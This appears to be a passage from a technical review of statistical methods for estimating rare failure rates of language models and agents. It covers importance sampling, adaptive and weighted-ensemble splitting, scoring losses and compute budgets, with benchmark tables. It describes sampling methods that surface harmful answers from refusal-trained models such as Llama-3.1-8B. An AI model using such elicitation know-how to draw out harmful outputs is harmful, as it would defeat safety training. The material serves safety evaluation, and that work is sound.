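Here E is the average over ordinary runs of the model, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. To use the identity, the tester generates text as usual, records the probability the model gives v at each step, stops if v appears, and adds up the recorded probabilities. The average of these sums over many runs is an unbiased estimate of p.

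Summing the model's probabilities for v gives a more precise estimate than counting how often v appears. If the model gives v a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰ at each of ten steps, every run contributes about 10⁻⁹, even though v almost never appears. The error depends on how much the sums vary between runs. For the rarest GPT-2 Small event, the reported error implies that a single run's sum has a standard deviation of about 7.5 times its mean. For a plain count of the same event, the ratio is about 16,000. Averaging over a million runs divides both ratios by 1,000, which leaves an error of under 1% for the sums and about 1,600% for the count. Matching the sums' precision by counting would take nearly five trillion runs. One set of runs also provides reference values for every token in the vocabulary, because the model computes all the next-token probabilities at each step.

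The table shows the rarest event of each kind on GPT-2 Small and on Gemma-2, a model about twenty times larger. The last column is the error that counting would give with the same number of runs.

| Event | Runs | Reference | Relative standard error | The same, by counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, GPT-2 Small, 50 tokens | 1,024,000 | 3.97 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.74% | 1,570% |
| One token, Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 1,024,000 | 1.08 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3% | 3,010% |
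| Three tokens in order, GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 512,000 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.2% | 125% |
| Three tokens in any order, GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 512,000 | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.2% | 72% |
| Profanity, GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 512,000 | 8.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 15% | 15% |
| Profanity, Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 512,000 | 6.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 18% | 18% |

These references are still estimates, and their standard errors come from the same runs as the averages. Suppose one run in ten million begins with a phrase after which the model picks the target token 1% of the time. Such runs add 10⁻⁹ to p, but there is about a 90% chance that a sample of a million runs contains none of them. The reference and its standard error would then both be too low. A reference near 10⁻⁹ is therefore worth repeating with a larger sample, or with prompts that lead the model towards the target.

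Yang and colleagues give the estimators under test only the yes-or-no outcome of each run, not the identity, because most real failures have no such formula.

In the ordered event, the model has to produce three target tokens in a given order, with gaps allowed. The rarest example is "the", then "was", then "connect". A run contributes to the reference only if "the" and then "was" appear in it. For those runs, the tester adds up the model's probabilities for "connect" from that point on. Most runs contribute nothing, which is why the reference has a larger error. Estimation is also harder, because the estimator has to make a whole sequence more likely, and the token it needs next depends on what the model has already written.

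In the conjunctive event, the same three tokens may appear in any order. The reference probability is the sum of the model's probabilities for the last missing token whenever exactly one is missing. An importance sampler has to cover every order in roughly the right proportions. A sampler that produced only outputs with "the", "was" and "connect" in that order would give an estimate of about a third of the true probability, as the references in the table show. In Yang and colleagues' tests, getting 95% of estimates within a factor of ten required 512 samples for an ordered event with probability 5.75 × 10⁻⁶ and 4,096 for the conjunctive event with probability 3.72 × 10⁻⁶.

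The profanity event occurs when a simple classifier gives the whole text a score above 0.999. The classifier adds up a fixed weight for each token, so many different combinations of words can cross the threshold. No single token completes the event, and Yang and colleagues resorted to counting how often it occurred in samples, which limits the reference rates to much more common events. A tester could do somewhat better by averaging over the last token. Once all the other tokens are known, the tester can calculate how much weight the last token needs. The chance of crossing the threshold is then the sum of the model's probabilities for all tokens with enough weight.

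The first-hit identity also works for agents that use tools. The derivation needs the model's probability for the next token given everything before it, which can include tool output. For example, an agent might choose each action by writing one letter from a menu, where the failure is choosing "D" for delete. The tester can then add up the model's probabilities for "D" at each choice.

### Which difficulties to plant

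Yang and colleagues deliberately give their methods a helpful search signal, such as the model's average log-probability for the target token. This isolates the problem of covering many routes, but the events don't test what happens when the signal is misleading. Structural reliability, the branch of engineering that estimates how often structures fail under random loads, has a longer tradition of such tests. Engineers in this field use a form of splitting called subset simulation, in which the progress score is a function that falls to zero at failure.

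Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, argues that a new method needs counterexamples as well as successes, and constructs several. In one, the inputs u₁ and u₂ are independent standard normal variables, and the structure fails if u₁ > 4 or u₂ > 5. The exact failure probability is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and 99% of it comes from the first condition. However, the score that guides the sampling improves slowly until u₁ passes 3.5, while it improves quickly as u₂ grows and slows down only beyond 2. The samples therefore move toward high values of u₂. If a run loses all the samples leading to u₁ > 4, it will report only the probability of the second condition, about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is 110 times too low.

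Breitung also reports that changing only the score, with the same failure conditions, moved an estimate from 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. The change is meant to create a difficulty by making the score for the likelier route nearly flat until just before failure. The printed formula doesn't create that difficulty, because the flat part is so low that it determines the ranking almost everywhere, and lower values of it still lead towards the likelier route. Multiplying that part by about 20 would produce the intended difficulty. Test designers should check that any difficulty they plant has the effect they intended.

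*Robustness of Subset Simulation to Functional Forms of Limit State Functions* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2017) studies how the way engineers write the score affects the estimate. *Subset sampling method*, a page in the documentation of the widely used software package OpenTURNS, warns users that such counterexamples exist and advises them to use what they know about the system.

Having several failure routes causes trouble even with a sensible score. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022) note in *Niching Subset Simulation* that subset simulation often fails to explore all the relevant regions in such cases. In another of Breitung's examples, the failure region has four separate parts. Of 50 runs, nine found all four parts, 29 found three, 11 found two and one found only one. Breitung suspects that this leads to underestimates. However, the four parts are mirror images of each other, so the chance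 of getting from one level to the next is the same in each. A run that loses one part can copy more samples in the others and still get the total about right. To test accuracy, the routes should differ, and the most dangerous one should look unpromising at first.

How much each route contributes to the failure rate also matters. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) uses a classic problem with four failure conditions, modified to make failure rarer, and gives the failure probability as 5.596 × 10⁻⁹ with an error of about 0.04%. Two of the conditions are straight lines, and together they account for 5.595 × 10⁻⁹. An estimator that completely missed the other two routes would still be almost exactly right.

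Misleading scores, delayed consequences and long horizons can all be added to the ten-level walk without losing the exact answer:

| Change to the original walk | Difficulty | Exact p | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first step, jump to failure with probability 10⁻⁵ | Second failure route | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 78% of failures skip all the levels |
| Half of all runs climb a decoy ladder, rising with probability 0.4 and ending harmlessly at level 9 | Misleading score | 1.43 × 10⁻⁶ | Decoy runs that reach level 9 outnumber real ones by about 1,170 to 1 |
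| On the first step, make a hidden mistake with probability 10⁻⁵, after which the run counts as a failure wherever it ends | Delayed consequence | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | Nearly all runs with the mistake sink to level 0 before they fail |
| Use 56 levels, rising with probability 0.45 | Long horizon | 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ | A failing run takes 460 steps on average, up from 14 |

The decoy halves p because only half of the runs are on the real ladder. A splitting run with 1,000 copies at level 9 would have, on average, fewer than one copy that could still fail. The hidden mistake has the same p as the shortcut, since it also leads to certain failure, but it can't be detected from the level. To solve this version, the tester adds the mistake to the state, which doubles the number of equations. An agent that misreads an instruction early and acts on the misreading an hour later has the same structure. *Time-Sensitive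 Importance Splitting* (2025) deals with a related case, failures that are rare because they need unlikely timing, where earlier automatic methods of building a score don't help.

### Keeping the answers hidden

A developer who knows the exact answer can adjust an estimator until it gets that answer. The Black-box Reliability Challenge's *Introduction* describes how TNO, a Dutch research organisation, dealt with this in a 2019 contest. The organisers complained that earlier comparisons allowed "unrealistic exploration of the reliability problem by the analyst". They kept the score functions on their own servers. Participants sent in values for the random inputs, received the resulting scores and submitted an estimate of the failure probability. Only the organisers knew the problems until they announced the results.

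The organisers of the Black-box Reliability Challenge published the functions and reference solutions after it ended, according to its *Results*. They also plotted each anonymous submission against the reference and the number of function calls used. The number of calls matters because almost any method succeeds with enough of them. Comparisons can be larger when the functions aren't hidden. *Active learning for structural reliability* (2021) tried 39 strategies on 20 problems, producing more than 12,000 solutions in total.

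Published reference values need checking. The Black-box Reliability Challenge's *Reliability problems* states that differences should be expected only in the second decimal of a reference value. One of the problems has two standard normal inputs and fails if X₁² − 8X₂ + 16 and −16X₁ + X₂ + 32 are both negative. The listed probability is 6.14 × 10⁻⁶, but numerical integration of the printed formula gives about 4.1 × 10⁻⁵, nearly seven times as much. Squaring X₂ in the second expression gives about 6 × 10⁻⁶, so the printed formula is probably missing an exponent. An estimator that correctly solved the printed problem would therefore appear to be wrong by a factor of seven. Computing each reference in two independent ways, from the same code that the estimators will run, would catch such an error before any estimator is judged against it.

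## How should an estimate be scored against the truth?

When a test event has a known failure probability p, the tester can compare the estimator's result, written p̂, with p. One comparison is weak evidence. For example, an estimator that returns 0.5p in 95% of runs and 10.5p in the other 5% is unbiased, because 0.95 × 0.5p + 0.05 × 10.5p = p. But a single run will most likely return half the true value and give no sign of the occasional tenfold overestimate.

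### Repeated runs on many events

An error that occurs in a fraction f of runs has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 3/f runs, by the arithmetic behind the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth, a tester needs 59 runs if every run's estimate is that close, and more if any is not.

Yang and colleagues drew 64,000 samples for each event and method, enough for 500 estimates of 128 samples each. For their own method, all 500 estimates came from one modified model, trained once for that event. The spread of these estimates therefore leaves out variation between training runs, which could be included by retraining the model for each estimate.

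An estimator also needs to be tested on many events, not just repeatedly on one. Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS, their version of adaptive splitting, five times on each of 264 target tokens. The five estimates for a token usually agreed closely, but the errors differed greatly from token to token. Differences between repeats accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance of the log error. A tester who tried only one token could have seen five similar estimates that were all wrong by a factor of a thousand.

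### Five measures on the same ten runs

Suppose p = 10⁻⁶ and ten runs of an estimator return 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 4.0 millionths. Each run also reports a nominal 95% interval from one third of its estimate to three times its estimate.

| Measure | Definition | Result for the ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error | (p̂ − p)/p | −100% to +300%, average 0 |
| Relative mean squared error | Average of the squared relative errors | 1.20 |
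| Absolute log error | Size of log₁₀(p̂/p), ignoring its sign | Median 0.26, infinite for the zero |
| Rate of zero estimates | Share of runs that return 0 | 10% |
| Interval coverage | Share of intervals that contain p | 60% |

The average relative error is zero because the overestimates and underestimates cancel. A median log error of 0.26 means that a typical estimate is off by a factor of 1.8. The nominal 95% intervals contain the true rate only 60% of the time, so they are much too narrow.

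"Relative error" also has other meanings in this literature. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses it for the standard deviation divided by the mean. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) uses it for the square of that ratio. If the standard deviation is three times the mean, the relative error is 3 in the first paper and 9 in the second.

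The rate of zero estimates should be reported separately because a zero can look like a clean result. Yang and colleagues tested a rival method that explores possible texts through a chain of random changes. It estimated the probabilities of two more common events reasonably well, but it found no examples of three events with probabilities of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ or below, so it returned zero for each. They note that such chains can miss the event and still pass the standard check for convergence.

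### Why the relative mean squared error misleads

Relative mean squared error averages the squared relative errors of the runs. An underestimate has a squared relative error of at most 1, even if the estimate is zero, while an estimate of 10p has an error of 81 and an estimate of 100p has an error of 9,801. In the ten runs above, the single estimate of 4.0 accounts for three quarters of the total.

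This imbalance makes useless estimators look good. A program that always answers zero has a relative mean squared error of exactly 1, while the error for naive Monte Carlo with n runs is about 1/(np), or 780,000 for 128 runs at p = 10⁻⁸.

A test may also miss the largest errors. Suppose an importance sampler concentrates on a failure route that accounts for 10% of p, and reaches the route behind the other 90% only once in a million samples. With 1,000 samples per estimate, 99.9% of estimates are close to 0.1p. One in a thousand contains a sample from the neglected route, and that sample's large weight raises the estimate to about 900p. The true relative mean squared error is about 809. A test that repeats the estimate 100 times has a 90% chance of including no such overestimate, and the measured error would then be about 0.81.

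Yang and colleagues found this pattern in their data. Their worst estimates were for a token with a probability near 10⁻¹⁰. Those estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, yet they also showed the largest improvement over naive Monte Carlo in relative mean squared error.

Bai and colleagues instead use the same fact to defend some samplers with a large variance. If the neglected route contributes little to p, the huge overestimate almost never occurs at realistic sample sizes, and nearly all estimates are good. They propose directly requiring that p̂ be within a chosen percentage of p with high probability, using a moderate number of samples. Their proof covers problems in which the lesser routes become negligible as the failure gets rarer. They present the criterion as a complement to the variance and warn that it risks underestimation. With a language model, the tester usually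 cannot know whether the neglected route is the smaller one.

### The 95th-percentile log error

Yang and colleagues instead report the 95th percentile of the absolute log error over repeated estimates. A score of 1 means that 95% of estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. They count an estimate of zero as an infinite error, so an estimator that returns zero more than 5% of the time has an infinite score. In the example of the neglected route, the score is 1 whether or not the rare overestimate occurs.

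By the rule of three, naive Monte Carlo needs about 3/p runs to reach a score of 1. Yang and colleagues' importance sampler needs far fewer samples once it has been trained. On 60 single-token events for GPT-2 Small, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, estimates from 128 samples had an average score of 1.17, which means that on a typical event 95% of estimates were within a factor of 15 of the true probability. For events in ten-token outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the sampler needed about 350 samples on GPT-2 Small and 1,450 on Gemma-2 to reach a score of 1, while naive Monte Carlo would need around 100 million runs.

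This result is useful for rates that couldn't otherwise be measured, but a factor of 15 is large for a safety limit. The score also doesn't depend on how bad the worst 5% of estimates are. An estimator that is a million times too low in 4% of runs can have the same score as one that is never wrong by more than a factor of ten. Testers should therefore also publish the worst errors and whether those estimates were too high or too low.

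### The Itakura–Saito loss and its repair

Wu and Hilton needed one score for many tokens with probabilities spread over four orders of magnitude. With ordinary squared error, the most common tokens would have determined almost the whole result. They chose the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1,

which depends only on the ratio between the estimate and the truth.

The Itakura–Saito loss is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that someone who is unsure of p gets the lowest expected loss by reporting the average of the possible values, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Suppose p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁸. The chance that the next run fails is then about 5 × 10⁻⁵, and reporting this number minimises the expected loss. Squared log error is not proper, because its expected value is lowest for an answer of 10⁻⁶, which is 50 times smaller than the chance that the next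 run fails.

The loss is infinite when p̂ = 0, because it divides by p̂. Many of Wu and Hilton's estimates were zero, so they replaced every estimate x with axᶜ + b. They chose a, b and c to minimise the loss against the known probabilities, separately for each method and input distribution. When scoring a token, they fitted a, b and c on the other tokens only.

Parulekar and Liu object that the fit still requires true probabilities, which nobody has for a real rare failure. The fit also removes any consistent error, so an estimator that is always 100 times too high would get a perfect score.

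The fit probably affected the ranking. With the fit, Wu and Hilton's importance samplers did better than quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), their method of recombining parts of activations. When Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates, QLD had a much lower loss than both importance samplers on all three models. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in QLD's code, which may explain some of the change.

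### The shifted-power loss

Parulekar and Liu designed a loss that remains finite at zero without altering the estimates. For one event it is

∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from p to p̂.

Before averaging over events, they multiply each loss by p^(α − 2 − γ), which makes errors comparable across probabilities. The tester chooses three parameters:

- α sets the relative cost of underestimates and overestimates. At 1.5 they cost about the same, and above 1.5 underestimates cost more.
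- γ gives extra weight to rarer events. An event ten times rarer counts 10^γ times as much for the same relative error.
- ε is a very small number that keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero.

When ε and γ are both zero, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 1.5 gives 2(√r + 1/√r − 2), where r = p̂/p. The second loss is the same for an overestimate and an underestimate by the same factor. The table compares the measures for single estimates.

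| Estimate | Squared relative error | Absolute log error | Itakura–Saito (α = 2) | Shifted-power, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Infinite | Infinite | 103, for p = 10⁻⁸ and ε = 3.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| p/100 | 0.98 | 2 | 94.4 | 16.2 |
| p/10 | 0.81 | 1 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| p | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10p | 81 | 1 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 100p | 9,801 | 2 | 3.6 | 16.2 |

The loss for an estimate of zero depends heavily on ε. At α = 2, with Parulekar and Liu's ε, that loss is about 3,000 for an event at 10⁻⁹ and 30 million for an event at 10⁻⁵. When they varied ε over four orders of magnitude, their main comparisons between GA-AMLS and QLD held over almost the whole range, but the losses of the importance samplers, which often return zero, changed steeply.

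### A ranking that depends on the cost of underestimates

Parulekar and Liu found that the better of their two leading methods depends on α. The table gives the average losses with γ = 0; lower losses are better.

| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67.3 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 53.7 | 50.8 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47.0 | 27.6 | 857 | 4,547 |

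GA-AMLS scores better than QLD when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, though only barely on the 2-layer model. QLD scores much better when underestimates are penalized more, because it tends to overestimate. The same reversal appears between two older measures, squared log error and the Itakura–Saito loss, so the new loss is not the cause.

A few very low estimates may produce much of the gap at α = 2. On the 2-layer model, the hexadecimal strings alone account for over 90% of GA-AMLS's average loss of 20,500. That group has 159 tokens, and a single estimate near zero for a token with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ would explain the group's loss. Averages like these should come with the median and the number of extreme errors.

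### Which errors matter for a safety decision

For an assurance claim, underestimating the failure rate is more dangerous than overestimating it. An agent released on an estimate of 10⁻⁷ when the true rate is 10⁻⁵ will fail 100 times as often as its operators expect. An overestimate leads to extra testing or a delayed release, which is usually less harmful. Parulekar and Liu therefore suggest α = 1.5 for comparing methods and α between 3 and 6 for audits of catastrophic risks.

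That range for audits is very wide. At α = 3, the loss penalizes a tenfold underestimate 100 times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate, and at α = 6 about 350,000 times as heavily. Anyone using the loss should choose this ratio first and derive α from it.

Asymmetric scoring also rewards inflated estimates. Suppose an estimator is equally likely to return p/10 or 10p. Its average Itakura–Saito loss is 4.05. Multiplying every estimate by five reduces the loss to 1.62 without adding any information. In the extreme case, a program that always answers 1, meaning certain failure, has a loss between 10.5 and 19.7 for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. At α = 2, this program would score better than GA-AMLS on all three models in the table above, and better than QLD on two of them.

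Overestimates also cause problems. Parulekar and Liu mention false alarms and misdirected auditing. Overestimates can also hide whether safety training reduced a failure rate, if the size of the error differs before and after training.

A symmetric score therefore seems better for comparing estimators, along with separate figures for how often each one is more than ten times too low and more than ten times too high. Extra caution against underestimates then belongs in the upper bound used to make the decision. Testers can check how often that bound is at least the true failure rate p, and how far above p it usually lies. They need both figures because a bound of 1 would always pass the first check but would be too high to be useful when failures are rare.

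### What belongs in the budget

A fair comparison of methods must include the computing time each one uses. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) multiplies the squared relative error by the total computing time. For a plain average of independent runs, this product stays the same however many runs the tester makes, since doubling the runs doubles the time and halves the squared error. For a method with a long setup time, the product changes with the number of runs, so the tester has to compare the total time each method needs to reach a stated accuracy.

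Yang and colleagues' importance sampler is such a method. Training it for one event takes 38,400 trajectories, 300 times as many as the 128 samples in the final estimate. For ten-token outputs on GPT-2 Small, training takes 213 seconds and drawing the 128 samples takes 0.65 seconds.

Yang and colleagues report the savings both with and without training included. For single-token events between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ at this length, the trained sampler needs about 250,000 times fewer samples than naive Monte Carlo to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten. Including training, it uses about 1,750 times less computing time. For three tokens in order with p = 1.03 × 10⁻⁴, the sampler needs 113 times fewer samples, but naive Monte Carlo takes less than half the computing time once training is included. These figures exclude the experiments used to choose the method's settings.

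Wu and Hilton gave each method roughly 2¹⁶ model calls per token, but the real costs differed:

- One importance sampler used 50% more calls, because it discarded its first third as a warm-up.
- Both importance samplers also needed backward passes, the extra computation that shows how a change in the input would affect the output.
- QLD used the same 2¹⁶ samples for all 256 tokens in a group, while the importance samplers needed new samples for each token.
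- Both importance samplers had a setting that Wu and Hilton tuned outside the budget, by trying nine values on 100 more common tokens for every model and input distribution.

Sharing samples matters most. An importance sampler uses about 17 million calls for a group of 256 tokens. If naive Monte Carlo used that many samples, and shared them across all 256 tokens, a token with p = 10⁻⁵ would appear about 168 times, enough to estimate its probability to within about 8%. Importance samplers therefore have a much smaller advantage when all 256 probabilities are needed than when only one is.

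GA-AMLS is also much slower than QLD, taking 408 seconds per token on the 2-layer model compared with 1.3 seconds. Neither figure includes the time needed to produce the sample of activations that both methods start from.

A reasonable rule is to count toward an estimate's budget all the work a tester would have to repeat for a new agent or a new failure. This includes training, warm-up, tuning, failed attempts and the pilot runs used to choose a progress score or its levels. If several estimates share some of this work, the tester can divide it among them but should state how many share it. Naive Monte Carlo should then get the same total budget.

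## How accurate has splitting been on language models?

Splitting makes copies of whatever has come closest to failure. In the published tests on neural networks, the copies are either unfinished texts or complete inputs. Copies of an unfinished text soon differ because the model draws new random tokens for each one. For complete inputs, the program has to create the differences, so it changes each copy in small random steps and rejects any step that would take the copy back below the current level of closeness to failure.

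### Image classifiers

The earliest of these tests used complete inputs. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used adaptive splitting to estimate how often a random input makes a network violate a stated requirement. For an image classifier, the input is a slightly altered image and the violation is a wrong label. The progress score is the network's highest score for any wrong label minus its score for the right one, so the network fails when the difference reaches zero. Each level keeps the tenth of the inputs with the highest progress scores.

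If no violation exists, the progress score never reaches zero. The program therefore stops and reports a probability of zero once its running estimate falls below a chosen limit.

The main test used 500 requirements for a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification, which proves mathematically whether any input can violate a requirement, had already shown that 172 can be violated and 328 cannot. Splitting found violations of all 172, using 10,000 inputs and 1,000 steps per level. Naive Monte Carlo with ten billion samples missed the eight rarest. Both methods found no violations of the other 328, but splitting typically took three seconds and naive Monte Carlo three minutes.

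The two methods agreed closely on the more common violations. For the eight rarest, formal verification shows that violations exist but not how often they occur, so there is no known rate to check those estimates against.

Splitting's estimates became biased when Webb and colleagues kept half of the inputs at each level instead of a tenth, and the bias was greater for rarer violations. Taking more steps between levels reduced it. For images of handwritten digits, 250 steps gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. Colour photographs, which had about four times as many input values, needed more steps. On a larger network with about two million parameters, splitting with only 300 copies agreed with naive Monte Carlo on five million samples.

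Splitting suits image classifiers well because the score is exact for every input and usually changes gradually, and pixels can be changed by tiny amounts. It is harder to apply to language models because tokens are discrete and nobody can directly measure how close an unfinished answer is to becoming harmful.

### Copying unfinished texts

Liu and colleagues adapted weighted ensemble sampling, a form of splitting that chemists developed to simulate how proteins bind to each other. It needs no training, and the original model writes every token:

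1. Start N texts from the same prompt, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the model extend every text to the next checkpoint, leaving the weights unchanged.
3. Sort the texts into bins using a progress score.
4. Give each occupied bin roughly the same number of places. Fill them by drawing texts from that bin at random, with replacement, in proportion to their weights. This is the branching step: thinly populated bins gain copies, and crowded bins lose texts.
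5. Divide the bin's total weight equally among its new texts.
6. Repeat until the texts are complete, then add up the weights of those that fail.

Suppose eight texts each have a weight of 1/8. One is alone in a promising bin, and the other seven share a second bin. Each bin gets four places, so the promising text becomes four copies, each with a weight of 1/32. The four draws from the second bin each have a weight of 7/32. The total weight is still 1.

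Because each bin keeps its total weight, the choice of bins affects only how much the estimates vary. Liu and colleagues show that for large N the variance is approximately σ²/N, and that each intermediate checkpoint contributes this amount to σ²:

Σ (π_b² / α_b) × (U_b + V_b), summed over the bins b.

Here π_b is the probability that a text from the original model falls in bin b at that checkpoint, and α_b is the share of places the bin receives. V_b is the variance, among the unfinished texts in the bin, of the chance that a text will end in failure. U_b is the average variance that the next stretch of text adds to that chance. A good progress score therefore puts texts with similar chances of failing in the same bin, but it doesn't need to predict those chances.

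One possible score is the judge's rating of the text so far. This rating is not very informative at first, because a toxic story may begin exactly like a harmless one. Liu and colleagues therefore use a standard clustering method to group early texts by the model's internal activations, then switch to the judge's rating at a later checkpoint.

### The story test

The paper's main test used TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories, and a prompt about a girl who finds an old cabinet. A story counts as a failure if an automatic classifier rates it as sufficiently toxic. Each run used 14,336 samples, and the paper reports 40 runs per method. The reference failure rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ comes from ordinary sampling, which produced 13 toxic stories out of 1,048,576.

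The table also includes two rival methods that use importance sampling. One is from Angell and colleagues. The other, from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), guides unfinished texts to resemble, as closely as possible, the beginnings of texts that end in the target event. The row for naive Monte Carlo is calculated from the reference.

| Method | Average estimate (10⁻⁵) | ± (10⁻⁵) | Gap from reference | Runs returning zero | Gain over naive sampling |
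|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, layer 4 activations, then toxicity | 1.29 | 2.00 | 4% | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Weighted ensemble, layer 3 and final-layer activations, then toxicity | 1.25 | 2.07 | 1% | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Weighted ensemble, layer 3 activations, then toxicity | 1.19 | 2.93 | 4% | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Weighted ensemble, toxicity only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 50% | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, random bins | 2.14 | 7.00 | 73% | 91.2% | 0.18 |
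| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 11% | 12.5% | 0.47 |
| Angell and colleagues' importance sampler | 1.67 | 3.72 | 35% | 10.9% | 0.62 |
| Naive Monte Carlo | 1.24 | 2.94 | 0 (expected) | 84% | 1 |

The gain is the variance of naive Monte Carlo divided by the variance of the method, with the same number of samples. A gain of 2 means that naive sampling would need twice as many samples to reach the same variance. The gains of the two rival methods are calculated the same way as those Liu and colleagues report for the weighted ensemble.

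The ± figures must be standard deviations between runs. When every estimate is zero or more, the standard error of their average cannot exceed the average itself, and here every ± figure for the tested methods does. Dividing by √40 gives the standard error of each average, which is about 25% for the best two scores. The 1% and 4% gaps are therefore much smaller than the uncertainty in the averages, even before adding the 28% error in the reference. (The zero rates for the weighted ensemble match 1, 2, 3 and 31 runs out of 34, and none of them is possible with 40. With 34 runs, the averages would be slightly less certain.)

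The larger gaps, of 50% and 73%, are each less than one standard error, so they are not evidence of inaccuracy either. The weighted ensemble is unbiased whatever bins are used, so its average would approach the true value in every row if the runs continued.

The variation between runs is more informative. The variance with random bins is about 12 times the variance with the best activations. Binning by toxicity alone is worse than naive sampling, and the best activation scores are about twice as good. These comparisons are also uncertain, because a few unusually high estimates can dominate a standard deviation from 40 runs.

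Splitting with the best score returns an estimate of zero in 3% of runs, compared with 84% for naive Monte Carlo runs of the same size. But the estimate from a single run with that score still has a standard deviation 1.6 times the true probability, so a tester with one run could get an estimate far from the true probability even though the average is close to it.

The activation scores in the table were also selected from a larger set. An average with a standard error of 25% falls within 4% of the true value only about one time in eight, so three results this close are more likely if the scores were chosen partly for their closeness to the reference.

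The variance was nearly six times as large with the toxicity score as with the layer 4 activations, but two common diagnostics would not have revealed this problem. With the toxicity score, 97% of the final stories were toxic, compared with 77% for the activations. The effective sample size, which measures how evenly the weight is spread over the toxic stories, was about 750 for both.

On another prompt, about a rhinoceros, the estimate using the toxicity score was off from the reference by 0.6%, and those using activation scores were off by 2% to 14%. Liu and colleagues then reused the same samples with a lower toxicity threshold, which raised the reference probability from 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.89 × 10⁻⁴. The weighted ensemble was within 2% of the new reference using the activation scores and within 14% using toxicity alone, but the two rival methods were about 60% too low. Their samples were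 concentrated on the most toxic stories and included too few of the milder ones that now counted as failures. The reference for the wider event contains about 300 failures, so its error is only 6%. This result is stronger evidence for the weighted ensemble than the 1% gap on the first prompt.

Four of the five researchers also proposed a multilevel version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo earlier in 2026. Liu and colleagues describe it as another method that learns a biased sampler and reweights the results. Their main comparisons include only the single-level version, so they don't show whether adding levels makes the learned sampler more accurate.

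### Harmful answers from a larger model

Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model trained to refuse them. They chose the activation score based on its performance on the stories, which is fairer than choosing it based on these results. Each method had 1,024 samples and five runs, and the reference probabilities came from 10,000 answers. Probabilities below are in thousandths. The last row gives the calculated standard deviation of naive Monte Carlo for a single prompt with the reference probability.

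| Method | Disinformation | Hate or harassment | Illegal goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 25.9 | 37.9 | 2.5 |
| Weighted ensemble, activations, then judge's rating | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 31.9 ± 7.6 | 3.1 ± 0.7 |
| Weighted ensemble, judge's rating only | 17.7 ± 4.1 | 20.6 ± 11.8 | 4.0 ± 1.5 |
| Angell and colleagues' importance sampler | 17.9 ± 6.3 | 21.3 ± 7.2 | 5.7 ± 1.3 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 11.8 ± 5.4 | 7.9 ± 4.2 | 0 |
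| Naive Monte Carlo, standard deviation | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.6 |

The weighted ensemble with activations came closest in all three categories, with gaps of 14%, 16% and 26%. But for disinformation and hate, its estimates varied at least as much as those from naive sampling would have. An ordinary sample of 1,024 would contain about 27 and 39 harmful answers in these categories, respectively, so splitting offers little benefit. It may have helped with illegal goods, where the expected number is under three, but five runs are too few to measure any improvement well. The test supports using activations on larger models, but it provides no evidence about failures as rare as those in the stories.

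Outside testers also can't access the activations of models they can use only through an online service. They would have to rely on the judge's rating or on a separate model's representation of the text.

### Splitting over internal activations

Tokens can't change gradually, so GA-AMLS, the method of Parulekar and Liu, works inside the network. Just before choosing a token, each of their small transformers represents the whole input as 512 numbers. GA-AMLS collects these activations from a sample of inputs, rescales them and fits a probability distribution to the result. It then applies adaptive splitting to points drawn from that distribution instead of to texts.

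The progress score measures how close the model is to outputting the target token. It is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, and the model outputs the target when this difference is above zero. The program moves the copies towards typical activations by following the slope of the fitted distribution, and rejects any step that takes a copy's progress score below the current level.

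The result depends heavily on the tails of the fitted distribution, because the sample used for fitting contains almost none of the extreme activations that cause a rare output. In one dimension, a normal distribution gives a probability of 10⁻⁹ to values more than six standard deviations above the mean. A Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation gives about 5 × 10⁻⁴, though both could look reasonable near the centre of the data. Parulekar and Liu chose Student-t distributions partly because normal ones had about five times the loss in their tuning experiments.

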